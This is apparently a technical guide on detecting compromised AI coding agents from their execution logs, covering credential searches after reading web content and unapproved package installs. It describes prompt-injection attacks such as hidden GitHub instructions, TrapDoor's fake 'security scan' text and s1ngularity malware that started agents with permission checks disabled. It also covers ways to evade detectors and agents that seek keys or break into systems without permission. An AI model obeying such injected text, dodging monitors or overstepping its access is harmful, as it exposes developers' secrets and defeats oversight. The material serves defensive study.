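# Detecting compromised AI agents from their execution logs: credential searches after outside content is read, and unapproved package installs

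## What an agent's logs record and what counts as compromise

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, fetch web pages, run commands and install software. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code often run on a developer's own machine, where they can access the developer's files, passwords and keys. An attacker who influences the agent gains some of that access. Security teams have searched the logs of ordinary programs for signs of intrusion for decades. Agents make this harder because nobody can predict an agent's next action from its source code.

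A natural way to start is to look for agents that search for keys just after reading something from the web, or that install a package nobody approved. Agents also do both in legitimate work, so it matters what the logs contain and exactly what "compromised" means.

### The agent loop

A program called the harness runs the agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a shell command. If it returns a tool call, the harness performs the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can involve hundreds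 of tool calls.

The model reads files and runs commands only through the harness, so the harness is a convenient place to keep a log. The harness also puts whatever a tool returns into the same prompt as the user's request. Codex labels the messages in its first prompt with roles that indicate how much weight each should have, but the model can still follow an instruction it finds in a web page.

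Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, points out that a harness runs its loaded tools and startup commands without checking where they came from.

### An example session

The following session is invented and serves as the running example.

1. The user asks the agent to fix a failing build of a Node (JavaScript) project.
2. The agent reads `package.json`, the file that lists the project's dependencies.
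3. It fetches a documentation page from the web.
4. It lists `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh`, the folders where Amazon's cloud tools and the SSH remote-login program keep their keys.
5. It reads `~/.aws/credentials`.
6. It installs a package named `build-fix-helper`, which is absent from the lockfile (the project's file of exact dependency versions).
7. It posts data to a host it has never contacted before.

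This looks bad, and a security team would want to know about it. But the list doesn't show why the agent went from step 3 to step 4, and working that out is most of the difficulty of detection.

### Spans, and what they leave out

The ordered record of one session is an execution trace, and it consists of spans, one for each action. The common format is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that programs emit about their own running. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a name, a start and an end time, a status, a set of attributes (key-value pairs), and identifiers for itself, its trace and its parent span. The parent identifiers turn a flat list into a tree. A simplified span for step 5 might look like this:

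```json
{
  "name": "execute_tool read_file",
  "trace_id": "7f3a91",
  "span_id": "c105",
  "parent_id": "a001",
  "start_time": "2026-10-05T09:14:31.208Z",
  "end_time": "2026-10-05T09:14:31.211Z",
  "status": "Unset",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "read_file",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_05",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {"path": "~/.aws/credentials"}
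  }
}
```

The status "Unset" is the default and means that the action finished without an error, so a successful theft has a perfectly unremarkable status.

The attribute names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared vocabulary for AI systems. The only attribute it always requires for a tool call is the operation name. It recommends including the tool's name and the call's identifier, and makes the arguments and result opt-in, warning that both may contain sensitive information. This is a sensible precaution because an attacker could steal file contents and passwords from the log, but it deprives defenders of important evidence. Without the arguments line, the span above would show only that a tool named `read_file` ran for three milliseconds. Step 2, the harmless read of `package.json`, would leave the same record apart from the times and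 identifiers.

The vocabulary is also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release there by 21 August. Arize maintains its own vocabulary, OpenInference, on top of OpenTelemetry. A detection rule written for one product may therefore look for a field that another product stores under a different name.

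What Claude Code records, for example, depends heavily on its configuration. According to Anthropic's documentation, tracing is off by default. When it is on, each user prompt starts a root span, and the model requests and tool calls that follow become its children. Each tool call has two child spans of its own, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution. The spans still redact prompts, tool inputs and tool content unless a separate setting for each is turned on. With the tool details setting on, the log event for a finished call includes its arguments, though Claude Code truncates any single value longer than 512 characters. The trace includes the text of a fetched page, where an attacker's instructions would be in step 3, only in version 2.1.283 or later with the tool content setting on.

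Logging defaults differ even among one company's products. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* notes that Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, includes prompts and tool details in its exports without any extra flag. Before drawing conclusions from missing data in an old trace, an investigator should find out which settings were on when it was recorded. Administrators should lock the export settings centrally so that a settings file inside a project can't turn the export off.

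### Three places where evidence arises

The execution trace covers what the agent asked for. What then happened on the machine is a matter for host telemetry, meaning the records of processes, file access and network connections that the operating system makes regardless of what the harness reports. Further evidence accumulates off the machine, at the registries from which package managers such as npm download software and at the cloud services that accept the developer's keys. For the example session the three look roughly like this, assuming that the trace includes arguments and that the host records file access:

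| Step | Execution trace | Host telemetry | Registry and cloud logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Read `package.json` | Tool and path | File opened | Nothing |
| 3. Fetch a page | Address, perhaps the text | Connection to the site | Nothing |
| 4. List key folders | The shell command | A shell process reading two folders | Nothing |
| 5. Read credentials | Tool and path | File opened | Nothing until somebody uses the key |
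| 6. Install the package | The install command | The package manager, its child processes, the files they write | Package name, version and time of download |
| 7. Post data | The command, if the agent itself issued it | Connection and destination | Nothing, unless the organisation runs the receiving service |

The trace is least complete for shell commands. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) observe in *AgentSight* that a single shell command is enough to escape monitoring inside the agent's own software, because the trace holds the command but not whatever the command set off. Installing a package, as in step 6, can run scripts that come with it, without any further tool calls. If such a script had sent the data in step 7, the trace would have stopped at step 6, and only host telemetry would show the connection.

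Host telemetry has the opposite problem, because it records every action but not the reason for it. Zheng and colleagues say that an agent writing a data-analysis script and a hijacked agent writing a malicious one look the same at this level. Host telemetry also produces a lot of data, since one build can start many irrelevant processes.

The obvious remedy is to join the two. Niemi's security team at Elastic, which makes log-search software, proposes matching Claude Code's events to endpoint records by time and machine. The agent's event supplies the command, and the endpoint record supplies the child processes, files and connections that resulted. Niemi takes the reason for the command from the user prompt that preceded it. That works for normal sessions, but in a hijacked one the preceding prompt doesn't explain the command, just as "Fix the build" doesn't explain step 5.

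Unlike records on the laptop, registry and cloud logs can't be edited by malicious code running there. But they cover a narrow range of activity and often show a compromise late. A cloud provider's logs show no sign that a key was stolen until the thief tries it. An organisation will usually get a download record tied to a particular machine only if its installs pass through its own registry or proxy. Still, some activity appears only in remote logs. For example, Niemi describes Anthropic's enterprise audit logs as the only source for use of the Claude website and for logins and permission changes.

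### What counts as a compromised session

A session is compromised if an attacker's instructions or code determine at least one of the actions taken in it. If an agent fetches a page full of hostile instructions and ignores them, the session is not compromised, even if the instructions appear in the log.

At least four different causes could put steps 4 to 7 of the example into a trace.

One is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads while working redirect it from the user's task. In the example, the instructions would be in the documentation page. Zheng and colleagues staged such an attack by telling an agent to clone and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then read `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts, and sent it to an outside server with a command disguised as a build step.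 Their monitor recorded the whole chain as 521 events, which it merged into 37, and a second language model judged the actions inconsistent with the task. This single staged case shows that injection can produce such a sequence, but not how often it does, or how often honest builds would be judged the same way.

Malicious code in a package or plugin does not need to manipulate the model. In May 2026, a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, was available in the marketplace for 18 minutes. Arize reports that it ran on roughly 6,000 developer machines and stole the credentials stored there. Because it ran as extension code rather than through the agent's tools, its file reads appeared in host telemetry and not in agent traces. Those machines were compromised even if every agent session on them behaved as intended. An attack a week earlier made the distinction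 between a compromised machine and a compromised agent less clear, because it wrote commands into configuration files that Claude Code and VS Code read and run. The commands remained after the developer uninstalled the package, so a later session could run the attacker's code with no install in its trace.

An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker involved. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In a more ordinary case, a build fails because a download needs a login, and the model infers that a key would help and looks for one without being told to or given permission.

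The same seven steps could also come from legitimate but unusual work. The build might fetch a file from private Amazon storage, and the user might have said an hour earlier that the agent should use her AWS login. A colleague might have published `build-fix-helper` the day before, and the unfamiliar host might be the team's new test server.

These cases differ mostly in the text of the page, the code of the package and what the user had allowed, rather than in the list of actions.

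### Anomalous, forbidden and compromised

People who write about agent security tend to use these words interchangeably, but a detector built for what one of them describes can do badly at detecting what another describes.

A session is anomalous if it departs from what agents of that kind normally do. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, give this a formal definition. Writing $\mathcal{P}$ for the sequence of tool calls in a session, they set

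$$Normal(\mathcal{P}) = Struc(\mathcal{P}) \wedge Sem(\mathcal{P}),$$

where $Struc$ holds if the tools and their order match patterns seen before, and $Sem$ holds if the steps make sense together as a way of doing the task. A sequence that fails either test is abnormal. No attacker appears in this definition, and Liu and colleagues are clear that an anomaly can have innocent origins. A user may ask for something outside the agent's purpose. A tool may return nonsense without any ill intent, as when a clinic's triage tool assigns a patient with a cough to psychiatry. Deliberate manipulation of a tool's output is only one of the possibilities they list.

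Whether an action is forbidden depends on the organisation's rules about what an agent may do, and compromise depends on who determined the action. Each can occur without the others:

- **Anomalous only.** A team asks its coding agent, for the first time, to turn the project's documentation into audio files. The agent runs tools it has never used before. The rules allow it and there is no attacker.
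- **Forbidden only.** A company requires a review before anyone adds a dependency, but under deadline its developers let their agents add a popular testing library without one, week after week. The installs are harmless and statistically normal, and they break the rule every time.
- **Compromised only.** Hidden text on a web page steers the agent toward the attacker's preferred library, which happens to be on the approved list already. Every tool call is ordinary and permitted, yet an outsider made the choice.

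The last case is hard to detect from logs because neither a model of normal behaviour nor a policy check would flag it. The example session is easier to flag, since step 6 breaks the rules of any organisation that requires the lockfile, and steps 4, 5 and 7 are unusual for a build repair. But nobody can tell whether the session is compromised without knowing what that page and that package contained.

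### How detectors are scored

A detector is a rule or a trained model that flags sessions or scores them. Four measures appear repeatedly in the literature on detectors.

- **Recall** is the share of compromised sessions that the detector flags.
- **False positive rate** is the share of honest sessions that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged sessions that are in fact compromised.
- **AUROC** is the chance that the detector scores a random compromised session above a random honest one, so that 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

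Suppose an organisation has 1,000 honest sessions and 10 compromised ones, and a detector flags 20 of the honest sessions and 9 of the compromised ones. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%, but its precision is 9 out of 29, or 31%, so about two in three alarms are false.

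## Searching for credentials after reading outside content

In steps 3 to 5 of the example session, the agent reads a web page, looks through the folders where the developer keeps keys, and opens one of the files. Before a program can search traces for this pattern, someone has to decide what counts as outside content, what counts as searching for credentials, and how long after the reading the search may come, and these choices determine which attacks the program catches.

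The order of actions matters because each one is ordinary on its own. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor with a similar rule. Once an agent has read untrusted content, it needs fresh confirmation before it sends anything out. The researchers wrote a short trace that breaks this rule using only calls that also appear in a permitted trace. A guard that checks one call at a time can't catch the violation, but ContrAgent does because it keeps track of earlier calls. The example shows why a rule needs to account for earlier calls, but the researchers wrote it to make that point, so it doesn't measure how well such a rule works against real attacks.

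### What counts as external retrieval

External retrieval is any action that brings content from outside the trusted workspace into the agent's context, meaning the text the model receives. It's tempting to define this by tool, so that a web fetch counts and a file read doesn't. But as *Agenra* (2026) points out, a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. The better question is who could have written the content. *Agentao* (2026) lists web pages, documents, tool responses, plugins, repositories and even other agents among the possible sources of hostile input. For a coding agent, the main ones look roughly like this:

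| Content | Who can write it | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | A fetch call with an address |
| Issue, comment or email | On GitHub, anyone with an account; for email, anyone who knows the address | A call to the issue tracker or mail tool, or nothing if the harness put the text into the first prompt |
| Package README | The package's publisher | A file read, often inside the project folder |
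| Tool description | Whoever runs the tool server | Often nothing, because the harness loads descriptions before the first tool call |

A simple path check mistakes package READMEs for the team's own files, because npm puts packages in a `node_modules` folder inside the project. A detector should count that folder as external. For tool descriptions, there may be no span to mark as a retrieval. The simplest fix is to treat a session as exposed from the start if it loads tools from a server the organisation doesn't control.

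In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) measured how often people plant hidden instructions on GitHub. They searched 142.7 million issues, comments and pull requests (proposed code changes) for text that GitHub doesn't display but that agents receive. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items, and 19 of the 43 tried to steal secrets. Almost all the attacks were in issues, which outsiders can open and which a project's sorting agent often reads first. When the researchers replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No attack succeeded after they stripped out HTML comments, the notes in a page's source that browsers don't show.

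Their count leaves out instructions in visible text, so the true number of attacks is probably higher. An investigator is better off reading the raw text of an issue, because the page on GitHub's site may not show hidden instructions.

A README can also be unsafe even after a developer has looked it over. In a study for *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), 15 people reviewed READMEs that contained injected instructions, and none marked the instructions as suspicious. The researchers had asked them to review for clarity rather than security, so this is evidence about casual reading, not careful audits.

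### What counts as enumeration

Credential enumeration means looking through several places that hold secrets. Using a credential is different. An agent that uploads a build to Amazon storage has to read the AWS key, but it has no need for the SSH keys and the npm token as well. A workable definition counts any of the following as enumeration:

- access to two or more secret stores, such as `~/.aws`, `~/.ssh`, `~/.npmrc` or a project's `.env` file;
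- a command that prints all environment variables, the named values a program inherits when it starts, which often include keys;
- a recursive search for file names or text typical of keys.

The detector should count credential stores rather than files, because one SSH login can read both a settings file and a key from the same folder. Listing a folder counts as access, since the file names show which keys exist.

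Requiring two stores is a judgement call, and it lets an attacker who wants one particular key stay under the threshold. Nakibly and Babo found an example of attempted theft without enumeration in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Hidden text in an issue told the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy a single GitHub token to a place where a later step could expose it.

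The definition is harder to apply to shell commands. When an agent uses a dedicated file-reading tool, the span records the path as a separate field, but in a shell command the path is somewhere in a string, perhaps behind a variable or a wildcard. *Tether* (2026) includes two versions of a rule that forbids uploading a file copied from a listed server unless the agent has rewritten the file since. The version for dedicated writing and copying tools can track the file from call to call, while the version for a general shell tool can only approximate the rule. An enumeration rule has the same weakness with shell commands, so host telemetry is the better source for them where it records file access.

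### What "after" means

Retrieved text can influence the agent only once the harness has put it into a prompt. Some harnesses let the model request several tool calls at once. If the model requests a page and a key file together, the page can't have caused the file read, even if the page arrived first. A credential search should therefore count as coming after outside content only if the model requested it in a later response than the one that requested the content.

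A detector also needs a limit on how long after the agent reads outside content a credential search still counts. The strictest limit covers only the agent's next tool call. It produces few chance matches, but it misses the search if the agent makes even one harmless call first.

The loosest version of the rule flags any credential search later in the session than a retrieval. Because the harness keeps adding to the same prompt, an instruction read at step 3 may still be in the prompt at step 300, unless the harness has dropped or summarised it. But coding agents often read documentation early. If nearly every session begins with a retrieval, nearly every credential search comes after one, and the retrieval condition filters out almost nothing.

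A window of a set number of minutes or calls is the obvious compromise, but there is little evidence for choosing its length. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked three public collections of recorded agent sessions and found that they preserve the order of calls but have no real timestamps, so nobody can use them to test whether ten minutes works better than an hour. A team without its own data could match outside reads to later credential searches across the whole session and rank the alerts by the number of calls between them.

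### The rule applied to the example

In the pseudocode below, `turn` is the number of the model response that requested a call, and `window` is the maximum distance allowed, which can span the whole session.

```
retrievals = []
stores = {}

for span in trace:
    recent = [r for r in retrievals
              if r.turn < span.turn and distance(r, span) <= window]
    if recent:
        stores.add_all(secret_stores(span))
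        if (size(stores) >= 2
            or prints_environment(span)
            or searches_for_keys(span)):
            return alert(recent, span, stores)
    if is_external(span):
        retrievals.append(span)
```

At step 3 the agent fetches the documentation page, and the rule adds that span to `retrievals`. At step 4 the agent lists `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh`, which are two credential stores in the turn after a retrieval, so the rule raises an alert whichever definition of "after" the team chose. The alert comes before the agent opens the credentials file at step 5, so a harness that runs the rule live could still block the read.

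If the agent had skipped step 4 and gone straight to `~/.aws/credentials`, it would have accessed only one credential store, and the rule would not have triggered an alert. The rule can't distinguish that session from one in which the build needs the AWS key. An uncompromised agent can also match the full rule, for instance when a user asks for help with a broken login.

### Arize's off-tree read monitor

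In June 2026 Arize published a simpler monitor that counts off-tree reads, which are file reads outside the agent's project directory, and raises an alert if there are any. It does not take retrieval into account.

A short function classifies each path. If the path is inside the workspace, the read is fine. If it is any other absolute path, such as one in a home directory or a system folder like `/etc`, the read is off-tree. The workspace check has to come first because most projects are themselves inside a home directory. When the session ends, the code attaches the number of off-tree reads, the total number of reads, and a sample of the off-tree paths for investigators to the session's root span. The monitor adds up the off-tree counts from the last 24 hours and fires if the sum is above zero.

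The published function only compares the beginnings of path strings, and Arize recommends a more robust comparison for real use. A relative path such as `../other-project/.env` starts with none of the listed prefixes, so the function treats it as part of the project. A detector should resolve every path to an absolute path before comparing it.

To demonstrate the monitor, Arize generated ten normal sessions, each reading three or four files inside a demo project, and one simulated theft. The theft session read `package.json` and then seven files outside the project, including npm, AWS and SSH credentials, which triggered the monitor. The paths were only strings, and no real files were involved. The normal sessions were designed to contain no reads outside the project, so they couldn't have caused a false alarm. This vendor demonstration confirms that the parts of the monitor work together,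 but it doesn't measure a detection rate.

In the example session, the monitor would count one off-tree read, at step 5, and fire. It would not count step 4, because listing a folder through the shell isn't a file read. The result would be the same if the agent had never fetched the page.

A threshold of zero is impractical unless the team adds exceptions. Python developers often keep a project's interpreter and libraries in a virtual environment, a folder that may be outside the project directory. Package managers keep downloaded files in a cache, usually in the home directory. An agent that investigates an error in a library will open files in both places.

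If 5% of uncompromised sessions include such a read and a team runs 50 sessions a day, the chance of a day without a false alarm is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Because the monitor sums over 24 hours, one harmless read keeps the total above zero for a day. A real theft during that day would raise the total but might not trigger a new alert.

Arize suggests an allowlist of trusted locations, such as the virtual environment and the cache directory. The list should be narrow. Hugging Face's tools, for example, keep an access token under `~/.cache/huggingface` by default, so allowing everything in `~/.cache` would hide reads of that token.

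### s1ngularity: a search with no retrieval before it

The s1ngularity attack happened in August 2025, nine months before the Nx Console attack. *S1ngularity*, the Nx project's own account, written by Strumpflohner, says that attackers stole the token the project used to publish its JavaScript build tool on npm. The malicious versions they published ran a script when installed and stayed on npm for four hours.

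*Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) is the security company Socket's analysis of the script. The script looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q and tried to start them with their permission checks off. It prompted the agent to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets or cryptocurrency wallets and to write their paths to a list. The script then read the listed files itself and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository in the victim's account.

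The rule that flags credential searches after outside content is read would not have fired, because the attacker's instructions were the opening prompt and the agent had read nothing from outside when it began to search. Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025) reproduces an entry from Claude Code's session log in which the malware's prompt has the role "user", the same role a developer's request would have.

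Arize's monitor could have missed the search too. The agent's job was to list files, and two versions of the prompt told it not to open them, or to open them only as far as necessary. Such a search can use only shell commands and directory listings. The script's file reads would appear in host telemetry but not in the agent's trace.

The enumeration half of the rule does fire, because recursively searching the home directory for key files counts as enumeration. A team that requires a retrieval first would miss this search. It makes sense to run enumeration as a separate, lower-priority rule and raise the priority when a retrieval came before it.

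Semgrep advised developers to search their Claude Code logs for the text of the prompt, and to search endpoint records for the options that switch off permission checks. Searching for the text works only after the prompt is public, and attackers can easily reword it. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* documents three versions of the prompt across the malicious releases. The process that started the agent, which only host telemetry shows, is a more reliable clue because developers rarely launch coding agents from a package's install script.

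The agents were unreliable at finding credentials. Wiz found that about half of the victims had at least one of the three tools. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions, and almost a quarter of the Gemini interactions failed because Gemini can access only the workspace by default. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and listed harmless files. The AI search led to stolen data in fewer than a quarter of cases, and about 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets.

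The script was much more effective without AI. It collected environment variables and the GitHub and npm tokens directly, and the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets. Even detecting every search by the agents would therefore have prevented only a small part of the damage.

### TrapDoor: instructions inside a package

TrapDoor is closer to the sequence the rule describes. The Hacker News (2026), citing Socket's findings, reports more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions, starting on 22 May 2026. They appeared on npm, PyPI (the Python registry) and Crates.io (the Rust registry), and targeted cryptocurrency and AI developers. Packages in the campaign carried hidden instructions for coding assistants to run "security scans", which found secrets and sent them out. The agent therefore read the attacker's text first and searched for secrets afterwards.

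Whether the rule fires depends on how the team defines its terms. If the instructions are in a file that the package manager placed in the project folder, the detector must treat that file as external for the rule to fire. The rule then fires if the agent searches several key stores with its own tools. But if a script does the scanning, the trace holds only the command that started it. Several of the npm packages included such a script, a shared file named `trap-core.js` that scans for credentials and checks whether AWS and GitHub tokens work.

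*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) uses the same arrangement in its tests. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to follow a project's README, and the setup script reads SSH and AWS keys while appearing to verify packages. The agent itself never opens a key file, so an enumeration rule can catch this only if it also covers files opened by the agent's child processes.

The label "security scan" can also mislead a reviewer, because an agent that obeys the instruction will explain its search as a precaution, which will sound responsible. A reviewer should compare the search with the user's request, which in the running example was to fix a build, not to audit the machine.

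### Attacks that separate the two halves

Even when an agent reads hostile text and then searches for keys, the rule may not connect the two events. The simplest reason is that the search may come long after the reading. A page might contain an instruction that applies only when the agent prepares a release, hundreds of calls after the fetch, and a short time window will have ended by then. Matching across the whole session solves this but also produces the many chance matches already described.

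Agents that save notes for later use can carry an instruction from one session to another. If an agent saves a malicious "project rule" on Monday and loads it on Tuesday, Tuesday's trace contains a credential search but no external retrieval. A defender can mark each note with the sources its session had read, and count loading a marked note as an external retrieval. If agents read the web every day, though, most notes will soon be marked.

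Harnesses can also divide a task among subagents, each with its own prompt. One subagent might read a page and report that the build needs deployment keys, and another might receive that report and search for the keys. A detector that examines each subagent separately can't connect the search to the outside content. It needs to join the subagents' traces and treat a report as external if the subagent that wrote it had read external content.

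Some projects also coordinate their own agents through hidden text posted publicly on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 cases, two-thirds of all the AI-directed text they confirmed in issues, pull requests and comments. The practice grew fivefold in four months. Anyone who can comment can imitate this text, so a detector shouldn't exempt it as internal communication.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need to search for credentials. If the harness starts with keys in its environment, the commands it runs normally inherit them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) adds that credentials can enter the model's context through printed output, such as when a program prints its settings as it fails. Once the agent has a secret this way, the only suspicious action left is sending it out. It's safer to start the agent with only the keys its task requires.

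### Order compared with content

The checks so far rely on the order of the steps. If the trace includes the page's text, a detector can also check whether the path the agent later opened appears in that text, and whether the user had mentioned it first. Such a rule has to carry the path from one step to another. *Sapien* (2026) presents a policy language that can do this. It extends regular expressions to store data from one tool call and compare it with data in a later one.

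Suppose the documentation page in the example contained instructions to inspect `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh`, and the agent listed exactly those folders in its next call. That match would be much stronger evidence that the page caused the search than the order of the steps. But matching file paths is unreliable. Legitimate documentation for Amazon's tools also includes `~/.aws/credentials`, so an innocent session can match. A malicious page can include an instruction to find "cloud credentials" without giving a path, and the model will still be able to find them. A match should therefore raise the priority of an alert, but the absence of one shouldn't rule out compromise. Proving that the page caused the search requires a record of what caused each action.

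Kekatos and colleagues measured what such a check can add, but for payments and emails rather than files. They used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test of agents under prompt injection. They compared a rule that flagged every action of a risky type with one that flagged such an action only if the payee or recipient had never appeared in the proper field of earlier account or directory data.

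| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any sending or sharing | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

For payments, the stricter rule removed nearly half of the false alarms and lost about one in nine detections. These figures come from only 25 honest banking runs, but the stricter rule also reduced false alarms when the researchers pooled 700 such runs from many models, clearing 75 that the simple rule had flagged.

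The gain is likely to be smaller for file paths. An attacker's account number has to come from something the agent read, because a model can't generate it by guessing. But the usual location of an AWS key is common knowledge, so an agent can search there without having read the path first.

Attackers can also tamper with the evidence. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like a directory entry, the payment check accepted the attacker's payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the check to accept only values returned by lookups the agent had actually made. This stopped the evasion they had tested without losing any detections.

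A rule that exempts file paths the user named should likewise take those paths from the harness's record of the user's input, not from any text in the prompt that resembles a request. Even that record can be wrong, since in s1ngularity malware gave the agent its prompt in the user's place.

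## Installing packages nobody approved

At step 6 of the example session, the agent installs `build-fix-helper`, a package that isn't in the project's lockfile. The install deserves at least as much attention as the credential search, because installing a package can run a stranger's code with the developer's permissions.

### What an install does

When the agent runs `npm install build-fix-helper`, npm looks up the name in a registry and chooses a version, normally the newest. It then downloads that version and every package it depends on, directly or indirectly. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that anyone who installs an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

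Some packages come with scripts that run during installation, for example to compile a component, before anyone has read the code. Some teams disable these scripts, but a package's code also runs when a program first imports it, and agents often import a new package immediately to check that it works.

A developer who types an install command has a chance to notice an odd package name, but loses that chance when an agent runs the command instead. In Bagmar and Saraf's experiments, the agent installed a package with the wrong name in 91 runs, and in 68 of those it flagged the mistake after the install. Someone who reads only the agent's closing message might think it had prevented the attack, so an investigator should check whether the warning came before or after the install.

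### How installs appear in logs

A rule that searches shell commands for `npm install` or `pip install` followed by a name catches only the plainest form.

| Form | Typical command | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Named install | `npm install build-fix-helper` | The exact version and all the dependencies |
| Install from a file | `npm ci` or `pip install -r requirements.txt` | Every package name, since the names are in the file |
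| One-off runner | `npx some-tool` or `uvx some-tool` | That the command installs anything at all |
| Script from the web | A download piped into a shell | Whatever the script goes on to install |
| Install from a repository | `npm install` with a git address | That no registry has a record of it |
| Skill or plugin | Often none | The harness may install packages before the first tool call |

One-off runners such as `npx` download a package and run it in a single command. If `npx` can't find the package on the machine, it asks whether to install it. Eriksen observes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that agents agree, as most people do. A detection rule should also cover equivalents such as `bunx`, `pnpm dlx` and `yarn dlx`.

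If the package doesn't exist, npm prints an error with the code E404. Eriksen reports in *npx Confusion* that he got this error by following a database library's official documentation, so a single 404 is weak evidence of compromise. But if a name fails one week and installs the next, somebody has registered it in between. A team can check for this if it keeps a record of failed lookups.

Skills are folders of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *ai vs package management* shows a skill whose metadata lists packages to install from several package managers. It also notes that plugins for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, are npm packages.

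The lockfile is often the best record of installs inside a project. npm's lockfile stores the exact version, download address and content hash of every package, including dependencies that never appear in a command. Comparing the file before and after a session shows what the agent added. It won't show packages run through one-off runners, packages installed for the whole machine or scripts from the web, so detecting those requires host telemetry or registry logs.

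### Five ways to break the policy

An install is unapproved if the organisation's policy doesn't permit the package's name, version, source or content. Some policies also prohibit releases less than a set number of days old.

| Problem | What it suggests | Commonest honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | An invented, misspelled or planted package | The task needs a new library |
| Version outside the lockfile | A hijacked release of a trusted package, or a return to a vulnerable one | A routine update |
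| Unlisted source | Redirection to an attacker's server | A company registry or vendor's download site that nobody added to the list |
| Content that doesn't match its recorded hash | Somebody replaced the package after the team recorded the hash | A mirror repacked the file, or the publisher added a build for another platform |
| Release too recent | A malicious release that nobody has caught yet | The package manager picked the newest version |

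The last column is mostly judgement, because published counts cover only some of these cases. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests written by agents added a new dependency. A team that merges 1,000 of these requests would have about 13 new package names to review, which seems manageable. The number of installs is probably higher, since an agent may try a package and remove it before proposing its changes.

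Version changes are harder to review. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) reports 53,277 dependency changes, including removals and updates, in 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for humans, and a patched version usually existed. Reviewers who check an alert for a version outside the lockfile will therefore more often find a careless choice than an attack.

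A package version can match the lockfile and still be unsafe. Bagmar and Saraf tested agents on projects whose files required vulnerable versions of popular packages, and every agent installed those versions every time.

That was part of a larger experiment, in which the researchers put flawed setup instructions into realistic Python projects and asked agents to install the dependencies. They used nine combinations of harness and model. Summed over all nine, the agents avoided or flagged the problem before installing in these shares of runs:

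| Problem in the project's files | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 |
| Plausible variant, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| Untrusted registry at an outside web address | 30 of 90 |
| Extra registry listed inside the requirements file | 25 of 90 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |

Agents are evidently much better at judging package names than package sources. This is a serious gap because an extra registry can supply any package in the install, not only the one the team added it for. If two registries offer the same package, pip normally installs the higher version, whichever registry has it.

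Extra registries are also normal, so a rule that flags every one would raise many false alarms. Bagmar and Saraf found the option that adds an extra registry in more than 5,500 README files and 6,900 requirements files on GitHub. The address of one legitimate source, which supplies builds of the PyTorch library for Nvidia chips, appeared in over 10,000 requirements files. These are rough search counts that include copied projects. Exempting a short list of known sources would remove most of the false alarms.

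Detection depended on the harness as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted registry on the local machine in all 10 runs through Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 through GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught an outside registry in all 10 runs through Copilot CLI, but in none through Claude Code. A team can't assume that a model that caught a problem in one product will catch it in another.

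A hash mismatch should be rare, and package managers usually stop when they find one, so the log will show a failed install. The agent's next action is more important, because an agent told to fix the build may delete the lockfile and install again, which records the new content as if it were correct. A detector should keep the mismatch alert open even if the next install succeeds.

The age rule relies on other people finding malicious releases quickly. The s1ngularity packages were on npm for four hours, so even a one-day wait would have blocked them. The same wait also delays urgent security fixes and does little against attackers who keep their packages online for months.

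### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for someone to install the package, which is called slopsquatting. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the term came from a conversation about how a registry's records of failed lookups could reveal which invented names would be most valuable to register.

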